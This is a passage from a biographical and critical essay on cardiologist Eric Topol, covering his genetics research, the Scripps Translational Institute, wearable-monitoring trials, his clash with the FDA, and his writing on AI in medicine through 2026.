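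Wang and colleagues then pooled both groups' data and counted MEF2A mutations in 5 of 507 patients and none of 491 controls, which they called significant (P = 0.03). That figure matches a one-sided test, which looks only for an excess in patients; the usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. Weng, Cohen and colleagues replied in *Response to Wang et al* that the counts should not be pooled, because they had not fully sequenced the gene in their own controls. They had also found one of the Cleveland group's supposed mutations in an 80-year-old man without symptoms. The three older carriers had since had normal exercise tests or heart scans, whereas 9 of the 10 carriers in the Iowa family had fallen ill before 65.

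Liu, Niu and colleagues (2012), in *Variants in Exon 11 of MEF2A Gene and Coronary Artery Disease*, found the deletion in 5 of 1,045 Chinese patients and in none of 1,008 people with clear arteries. Adding their results to the ten earlier comparisons they listed gives 18 carriers among 7,531 patients (0.24 percent) and 7 among 8,931 controls (0.08 percent). This is a crude total across populations of different ancestry, and a few more carriers in either group would change it considerably. The deletion could still raise the risk somewhat, and Liu and colleagues thought it might be a rare cause. But the healthy carriers are hard to reconcile with a mutation that makes heart disease almost inevitable.

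A later review, *Myocyte Enhancer Factor 2A Plays a Central Role in the Regulatory Networks* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2023), concluded that no MEF2A variant had been consistently linked to coronary disease in people without a strong family history. ClinVar Miner, which tabulates a public database of gene variants, lists four MEF2A entries as disease-causing. All four come from OMIM, a catalog of published findings, rather than from genetic testing laboratories.

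GeneBank was more useful for studying blood chemistry. Stanley Hazen's group at the Clinic followed about 4,000 heart patients and reported in 2013 that those with high levels of TMAO had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Gut bacteria help produce this compound from nutrients in foods such as red meat and eggs. The study could not show that TMAO caused the harm.

### The institute at Scripps

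Topol moved to San Diego in late 2006 to set up the Scripps Translational Science Institute, which opened in 2007. Translational research tries to turn laboratory findings into medical care, and the institute's one essential aim was to individualize health care, according to Rutgers' *Scripps*. For Topol, this was partly a return to the subject of his college thesis, gene therapy. He also became chief academic officer of the Scripps hospital system, according to The Pink Sheet's *Topol to Scripps*. The institute later became the Scripps Research Translational Institute. It was already calling itself the "Translational Institute" when its parent rebranded as Scripps Research in August 2018, the Times of San Diego (2018) reported.

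The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has supported the institute since 2008 with Clinical and Translational Science Awards, which pay for research and for training scientists. The latest, worth $46.8 million over seven years, runs until April 2030, according to NIH's *Scripps Clinical and Translational Science Hub* (2023).

The institute's largest project is its share of All of Us, a federal program that aims to follow at least a million Americans for many years. Participants answer surveys, share their medical records and have basic measurements taken. They can also connect a fitness tracker and give blood, urine or saliva, from which laboratories read their DNA. Researchers use the combined data to look for links between genes, habits, surroundings and disease. The program tries especially to recruit people whom medical research has often left out.

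Many participants join through a hospital or clinic that belongs to the program. Topol's team runs The Participant Center, which recruits and supports people across the rest of the country. Its partners include blood centers, health insurers and technology companies, according to Inside Precision Medicine. In July 2016, NIH awarded Scripps $120 million over five years and soon raised this to $207 million, according to *NIH expands a five-year funding award to The Scripps Research Institute* in The Cancer Letter. A 2023 renewal offered up to $282 million over five more years.

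By then the whole program had recruited about 500,000 people, according to KPBS's *Scripps Research receives grant to diversify the All of Us medical database* (2023). The Scripps center had recruited over 97,000 of them, roughly a fifth, and had helped collect samples from over 44,000, according to NIH's *The Participant Center* (2024). So fewer than half of its recruits had given the samples needed for genetic research, since it is harder to collect blood from people remotely than to sign them up.

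The program's scientists reported in 2024 that its first 245,388 complete genomes contained more than 275 million variants that nobody had described before. The data are valuable for research, but most of the new variants have no known effect on health.

Funding has tightened since the renewal. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that supplied much of the program's budget, provided $419 million for fiscal year 2023 but only $36 million for 2025 and $31 million for 2026, its last year. The program now depends on what Congress gives it each year. NIH's *The Participant Center* (2023) lists an end date of February 2027 for the Scripps award, 16 months short of the planned five years. NIH can extend an award, but the $282 million was always a maximum.

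### Knowing your genes

Individualized medicine is based on the idea that people will benefit from knowing their genetic risks. Bloss, Schork and Topol (2011) tested part of this idea in *Effect of Direct-to-Consumer Genomewide Profiling to Assess Disease Risk*. They enrolled 3,639 adults, mostly through health and technology companies. The participants bought a discounted Navigenics test that estimated their risk of more than 20 conditions. The researchers asked them about anxiety, diet and exercise before the test and again about six months later.

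The 2,037 people who completed the follow-up showed no significant change in anxiety, fat intake or exercise, and about 90 percent reported no distress from the test. The findings supported neither critics' fears that genetic results would frighten people nor supporters' hopes that they would encourage better habits. The study had no comparison group, relied on people's own reports and lost 44 percent of its participants, so it could have missed changes among those who dropped out. But its result on behavior fits later trials. Hollands and colleagues (2016) pooled 18 studies in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* and found little or no effect on what people did.

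For the "Wellderly" study, Topol's team recruited people over 80 who had no major chronic illness, hoping to find genes that had protected them. *Whole-Genome Sequencing of a Healthy Aging Cohort* (Erikson, Bodian and colleagues, 2016) compared the genomes of 511 of them with those of 686 younger adults from a research group in Virginia. The healthy old people had a lower genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease and coronary disease. But they had as many rare harmful variants as the younger adults, and no more of the variants that earlier studies had linked to very long life.

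The lower risk is partly due to how the researchers chose participants. People who reach 80 without heart disease or dementia tend to have fewer genes that promote either one, so the finding supports existing estimates of genetic risk more than it reveals a new form of protection. The team also saw hints of genes that might protect against mental decline, but according to a summary in the European Genome-Phenome Archive, the group was small and the findings needed independent replication. They have not led to a treatment so far.

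### Wireless medicine

In 1999, while still in Cleveland, Topol became the first doctor on the medical advisory board of CardioNet, a company that monitored patients' heart rhythms at home and sent the readings over a wireless network. In a 2007 randomized trial of 266 patients with unexplained symptoms such as palpitations or fainting, CardioNet's system led to a diagnosis in 88 percent, compared with 75 percent for an older type of recorder. The trial did not measure whether patients lived longer or had fewer strokes.

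In 2009 Topol helped the philanthropists Gary and Mary West found the West Wireless Health Institute in San Diego, a nonprofit that promoted digital medicine as a way to lower costs. He became its vice-chairman and chief innovation officer. He also joined the board of Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors for people with diabetes, and in 2014 the telephone company AT&T named him its chief medical advisor.

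These roles are in tension with his 2005 break with industry, because he was now promoting digital medicine in books and lectures while advising companies that sold it. He broke no promise, since he had attributed the 2005 decision partly to his post at the Clinic, and his new roles were public.

### Getting rid of the randomized trial

In a 2012 commentary for Medscape, Topol proposed abandoning the randomized trial, the method behind GUSTO and most of his reputation. He argued that large trials treat thousands of people so that a few can benefit. Doctors could instead use genes and other biological markers to pick the patients most likely to respond, which might make the effects large enough to see in small studies. New cancer drugs aimed at particular mutations made this seem realistic.

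The proposal drew objections, and they are strong. A marker can identify people who would do well on any treatment, and without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether the drug helped them. Choosing the right patients can make a trial smaller, but a trial is still necessary. Vemurafenib, a drug for melanomas with a specific mutation, had shrunk most patients' tumors in early tests, but researchers still tested it in a randomized trial of 675 patients. After six months, 84 percent of those on the drug were alive, compared with 64 percent on chemotherapy.

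Clopidogrel (Plavix), a drug that prevents clots, is a harder case for Topol's view. Some people carry gene variants that make it work less well, and Scripps began testing its stent patients for them in 2009. Pereira and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized trial of 5,302 patients to see whether choosing a drug based on the test improved their health. Among carriers, 4.0 percent of those treated according to the test had a heart attack, stroke or other major problem within a year, compared with 5.9 percent of those given standard care. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The test may well help, but the evidence was still not conclusive eleven years after Scripps adopted it.

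### Patches and watches

Topol's institute continued to run randomized trials. One of them, mSToPS, screened people for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often causes no symptoms but can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. *Effect of a Home-Based Wearable Continuous ECG Monitoring Patch on Detection of Undiagnosed Atrial Fibrillation* (Steinhubl, Waalen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 2,659 members of the insurer Aetna, with an average age of 72. The researchers randomly assigned about half to receive a heart-monitoring patch by mail immediately and the rest to wait four months.

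After those four months, doctors had diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 3.9 percent of the immediate group and 0.9 percent of those still waiting, a difference of about 30 cases per 1,000 people. About a third of participants never completed the monitoring, so the gap might have been wider if everyone had used the patch.

Once both groups had been offered the patch, the trial could no longer compare them over a longer period. The researchers instead matched the 1,738 people who had worn it with 3,476 other Aetna members who had not. Over a year, more of the patch wearers started drugs to prevent clots, but the two groups had about the same number of emergency visits and hospital stays for atrial fibrillation. A three-year follow-up found fewer strokes, heart attacks and deaths among the patch wearers. The wearers had volunteered and followed the instructions, so they may already have been healthier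 or more careful.

A larger Danish trial, LOOP, gives a better idea of whether screening prevents strokes. Svendsen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 to usual care or to a small monitor implanted under the skin. Doctors found atrial fibrillation in 32 percent of those with the monitor and 12 percent of the others. Over about five years, 4.5 percent of the monitored group had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. If screening does prevent strokes, the benefit is much smaller than the number of new diagnoses suggests, perhaps because brief episodes are less dangerous than those doctors find without screening.

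In March 2020 the institute launched DETECT, a study of whether smartwatches and fitness trackers could help identify COVID-19. An infection can raise a person's resting heart rate and make them sleep more and move less. These changes are easier to spot against a person's own normal readings than against an average for everyone. Quer, Radin and colleagues (2020) reported in *Wearable sensor data and self-reported symptoms for COVID-19 detection* that the study enrolled 30,529 people in about ten weeks. Of the 3,811 who reported symptoms, 54 had tested positive for COVID-19 and 279 negative.

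The researchers measured how often their model gave a randomly chosen infected person a higher score than an uninfected one, which would happen half the time by chance. The model did this 71 percent of the time using symptoms alone and 80 percent with sensor data added, a real improvement but far from a reliable test. All 333 people already felt ill and had taken a test, so the study could not show that a watch would catch infections before symptoms began. A larger DETECT analysis in 2021 included people without symptoms and reached similar accuracy. Neither study compared participants who received warnings with participants who did not, so neither could show whether alerts would lead people to stay home or get treatment sooner.

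## How did Topol come to write about AI in medicine?

Topol came to AI because, from the late 1990s, gene sequencing and then wearable sensors produced far more data about each patient than anyone could read. In a 2023 interview, Woebot Health's *A.I. & Healthcare*, he said it had become clear that the problem was analysis and that AI would be the solution. He is not a computer scientist, so he taught himself about AI, partly by spending time with computer scientists. By then he was already writing for a large audience of doctors as editor-in-chief of Medscape.

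### Medscape and the letter to the FDA

By May 2013, Topol was running Medscape, WebMD's news site for doctors. That month he told readers in a letter that medicine was "poised for its biggest shakeup ever". Topol (2013) promised to cover the need to validate new technology as well as the excitement about it. He still held the post about ten years later, when Medscape introduced him at its online event *AI Is Here. Is Your Practice Ready?* In November 2025, his Medscape biography did not mention the post, so he had probably given it up.

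He published commentaries on the site and interviewed people who built AI. He and the physician and novelist Abraham Verghese hosted a podcast called Medicine and the Machine. TECHNATION has the transcript of an episode with Jeff Dean, who then led Google AI. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, was the guest in Medscape's *AI Comes to Medicine*.

The pandemic brought him a much wider public. Topol told Lederman and Calabrese that he began studying the COVID-19 data in early 2020 because official sources, including the World Health Organization, were "completely off track". By September 2022, about half a million people followed him on Twitter, according to TED's *Can AI make healthcare human again?*

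His most consequential piece for Medscape was an open letter in August 2020 to Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner. Topol objected to the agency's emergency authorizations of three COVID-19 treatments: hydroxychloroquine, remdesivir and plasma from recovered patients. Hahn had also said he was prepared to authorize a vaccine before its final trials were complete. Topol replied that this would make it impossible to establish that the vaccine was safe and effective, and told Hahn to retract the statement or resign. As he had over Vioxx, he accused the agency of failing to insist on evidence.

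Hahn stayed, and the two men talked. That fall the FDA told vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for authorization. This made it practically impossible to authorize a vaccine before the November 3 election, and President Trump attacked the rule. Topol celebrated on Twitter, writing that "Trump's plan was disrupted".

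Critics later charged that the rule had delayed the Pfizer vaccine by about a month. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked and applied on November 20, once it had the two months of safety data. The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11. More than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 in November, so even a short delay mattered. But the first doses were scarce, and many people feared a rushed vaccine. Topol's influence is hard to measure, because the FDA's vaccine scientists also wanted the longer follow-up, and nine manufacturers had publicly pledged not to apply before their final trials showed that their vaccines worked. His argument about safety was sound, but his tweet made it easier to portray the rule as a move against Trump.

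### From data to AI

Topol describes his books as a logical sequence. In *The Creative Destruction of Medicine* (2012), he argued that genome sequencing, sensors and scans could record a person's body as digital data, so that doctors could base treatment on the individual instead of on averages. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Creative Destruction of Medicine Will Happen* (2012), he said he expected patients to force the change on a reluctant profession.

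In *The Patient Will See You Now* (2015), Topol argued that patients should control their data by holding their own records, and should use smartphones to diagnose minor conditions such as skin rashes, ear infections and urinary tract infections. But patients and their doctors could not necessarily make sense of all that data, a problem he addressed in *Deep Medicine* (2019). He told Leadership Matters that all his books eventually prove accurate but that "the timing is just way off".

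In a passage from *Deep Medicine* that he read aloud for the podcast The Nocturnists, Topol described medical AI as "very short on real-world clinical proof". *High-performance medicine*, the review he published in Nature Medicine in January 2019, made the same point in more detail. He described how well AI could read X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides, but warned that most of the results came from old, stored images. An algorithm that does well on those images may do worse in a clinic, where the equipment and patients are different.

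### The gift of time

Topol's central claim in *Deep Medicine* is that AI can take over routine work, such as reading ordinary scans and writing up visits, and that doctors will spend the time this saves listening to patients and examining them properly. He calls this "the gift of time", and it is why he thinks a machine could make medicine more human.

There is now good evidence for the first two steps. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist instead of two read most of the low-risk ones. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) reports that the radiologists using AI also found about 30 percent more cancers than those working without it.

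AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's notes, have spread faster. Topol cites two studies from 2025. Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians at six American health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 52 to 39 percent after a month with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to test a new tool may be inclined to like it. In a randomized trial of 66 clinicians by Afshar and colleagues, those using the scribe were less exhausted but did not find their work clearly more fulfilling.

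The third step is the weak one, because doctors often do not control their own schedules. An employer that pays for a scribe may want more appointments in return. Topol acknowledges this, and writes that using AI to push more patients through would be "destructive". He argues that doctors should organize, as he urged in the New Yorker in 2019. In 2026 he again urged them to use their bargaining power to win longer visits, leaving simpler matters to chatbots, video appointments and virtual coaches.

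This reply depends on doctors wanting the same thing, and many are paid according to how much they do. So far the change in either direction looks small. Holmgren and colleagues (2026) found that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted scribes saw less than one extra patient a week. Olson's group counted room for more urgent patients as a benefit. Seeing more patients isn't always a loss, since someone who has waited three months may prefer a short visit now to a long one later. Topol has listed "shorter waits" among the benefits of AI, and without more doctors, shorter waits usually mean more appointments.

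### The review for the NHS

In 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's health secretary, asked Topol to review how the National Health Service (NHS) should prepare its staff for genomics, digital medicine and AI. In their report, published in February 2019, Topol's team predicted that 90 percent of NHS jobs would require some digital skills within 20 years. They also expected many patients with long-term conditions to monitor themselves at home with sensors, which would leave doctors more time for difficult cases.

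Most of the recommendations were about staff. The team wanted training in genomics and data for all clinical staff, new specialist posts for people who could work in both medicine and computing, and protected time for learning. They also wanted the NHS to adopt new tools only after testing them in practice.

Health Education England, the agency that then trained NHS staff, acted on part of this. It set up the Topol Digital Fellowships, which pay for clinicians to spend part of their week on a digital project, and started a program to teach staff about AI and robotics. Both were useful but small for a service with well over a million employees. The larger promise of more time for patients depended on staffing and computer systems, and the pandemic began a year after the report. Waiting lists then reached record lengths, which made it harder for the NHS to use any time saved for longer visits.

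### Ground Truths

Topol's main outlet today is Ground Truths, a newsletter and podcast he started shortly before a 2022 TED interview. It has more than 205,000 subscribers. The essays are free, and voluntary payments from readers support Scripps Research, including its summer interns. On the podcast, much as he did on his Medscape podcast, he interviews people who know more about a subject than he does. Guests have included Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for gene editing, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who appeared in *A.I. is not the problem; it’s the solution* (2023).

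In December 2023 he spoke with Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize. Hinton had wrongly predicted in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. According to ICT&health's *Nobel Prize for AI*, he told Topol that doctors would regularly use AI for second opinions within 10 to 15 years. Hinton also argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, really understand what they are told. Topol published the conversation under a title describing the models as having understanding and empathy.

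Topol is more cautious about AI and empathy. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that AI "isn't empathetic" but can choose language that makes patients feel understood. He cited a review of 15 studies. In 13 of them, people rated chatbots' written replies as more empathetic than those of clinicians. The comparisons were mostly of text, which leaves out a doctor's voice, face and touch. Still, Topol admitted he had not considered that machines could help with empathy. In *Deep Medicine*, he had expected AI to do the paperwork and leave empathy to doctors. He now thinks it might also coach them, for example by asking why they interrupted a patient after nine seconds.

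### Super Agers

In *Super Agers* (2025), Topol shifted his focus from helping doctors to preventing disease. He told Lederman and Calabrese that the average American's healthy years end at about 64, some 15 years before death. The main causes are cancer, heart disease and diseases such as Alzheimer's, which take around 20 years to develop. He argues that this leaves time to find the people at highest risk and act before they have symptoms.

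The method depends on multimodal AI, which analyzes several kinds of data together. For Alzheimer's disease, a model could combine a person's genes and family history with scans, medical records and p-tau217, a protein in the blood that can signal the disease years before memory fails. Doctors could then repeat the blood test to see whether exercise, better sleep or a drug was lowering the risk. No system does all of this yet. Topol's closest example is Delphi-2M, a model that researchers built with the records of 400,000 people in Britain and tested on nearly two million in Denmark. It estimates which diseases a person will develop over the next 20 years, and when.

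A good forecast does not by itself prevent illness. Topol's institute studied people who had bought genetic risk estimates and found that they did not noticeably change their diet or exercise. A forecast from many kinds of data might be more persuasive, and it could help doctors choose whom to treat with drugs. But it could also frighten people who would never have become ill, or lead to unnecessary tests and treatments. Trials would have to show that people who receive the forecasts stay healthy longer than people who don't.

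Topol applies a stricter standard than much of the longevity business, which he accuses of promoting supplements and expensive clinics without evidence. He is also less hopeful about cures than some leaders of AI companies, whose predictions he quotes in his 2026 essay. He told Scientific American in June 2026 that he expected huge advances in prevention but was "not as bullish or sanguine" about new treatments and cures.

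### Doctors working with AI

*Deep Medicine* assumed that a doctor with AI would do better than either alone. By 2025 Topol doubted this. He and Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher in medical AI, discussed experiments in which AI alone did better than doctors using it. In one, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with a chatbot scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the chatbot alone scored about 90 percent. The doctors often did not take its advice when it disagreed with them.

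"Simply giving physicians A.I. tools and expecting automatic improvements doesn't work," Topol and Rajpurkar wrote in an article quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025). They proposed dividing the work, so that AI might handle clearly normal X-rays alone, for example, while doctors concentrate on uncertain ones. This would save more time than having a doctor check every AI reading, but it would remove that safeguard. The experiments also used written cases, in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. In a clinic, much of the skill lies in getting those facts from the patient.

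Topol returned to the evidence in spring 2026 in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, where he complained that medicine was adopting untested AI while neglecting the AI it had tested. He counted 44 randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy. They consistently showed that the AI helped doctors find more polyps, yet it was not part of standard care. Chatbots had spread with almost no such trials. In a March 2026 survey of 1,700 American doctors, 72 percent used generative AI for at least one task and 35 percent used it in decisions about patients.

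Topol is right about the contrast, though he holds imaging to a lower standard than chatbots. He wants evidence that chatbots improve patients' health, but most colonoscopy trials counted polyps, many of which would never have become cancer. And much of the imaging work he wants doctors to use, such as estimating the risk of Parkinson's disease from a photograph of the retina, predicts disease without evidence that patients benefit from knowing their risk.

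### General and specialized models

In June 2026 Topol was surprised by a study in Nature Medicine in which general-purpose AI models beat tools made for doctors. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which draw on medical literature. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4 percent, OpenEvidence 89.6 and UpToDate 88.4, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0 percent and the specialized tools scored just over 60.

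These two tests favor the general models, whose developers may have trained them on the published questions and answers. OpenAI, which makes GPT, also created HealthBench. The third test is more convincing. Twelve physicians rated answers to 100 questions that doctors had really asked, without knowing which model had written each answer. The general models won again. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that many experts were not surprised, because large general models often overtake smaller specialized ones. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, noted that the general models' fluent style may also have impressed the raters.

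OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had once asked the company for access to its model for their own product. The researchers stood by the study and said they had disclosed their relevant interests. A later study found that OpenEvidence did better, but the company had helped run it and paid the doctors who rated the answers. Neither study measured patient outcomes, the evidence Topol had asked for that spring.

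### His views in 2026

Topol calls AI "the most transformative force of our time" and thinks medical schools should teach it. He often checks his own writing with Gemini or ChatGPT for anything he has missed, and sometimes finds their results better than an ordinary search. But he told Lederman and Calabrese that he had caught "blatant errors" many times, and that the tools help only if someone verifies their output. In scientific publishing, he worried most about researchers using AI to review other scientists' papers, which he compared to treating a patient without judgment or experience. He allowed that AI might have a role in reviewing later, since journals struggle to find willing experts.

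Topol has said less about the dangers of AI outside medicine. In the 2023 Woebot Health interview, he called misinformation "perhaps the number one concern", because AI could produce false text and images on a new scale. The pandemic had already shown him how easily false claims spread. In early 2024, he invited the former poker champion Liv Boeree onto his podcast to discuss "Moloch traps", in which competitors each have a reason to do something that leaves all of them worse off. In *Ground Truths*, he called her talk on the subject "apropos to the AI landscape that we face today".
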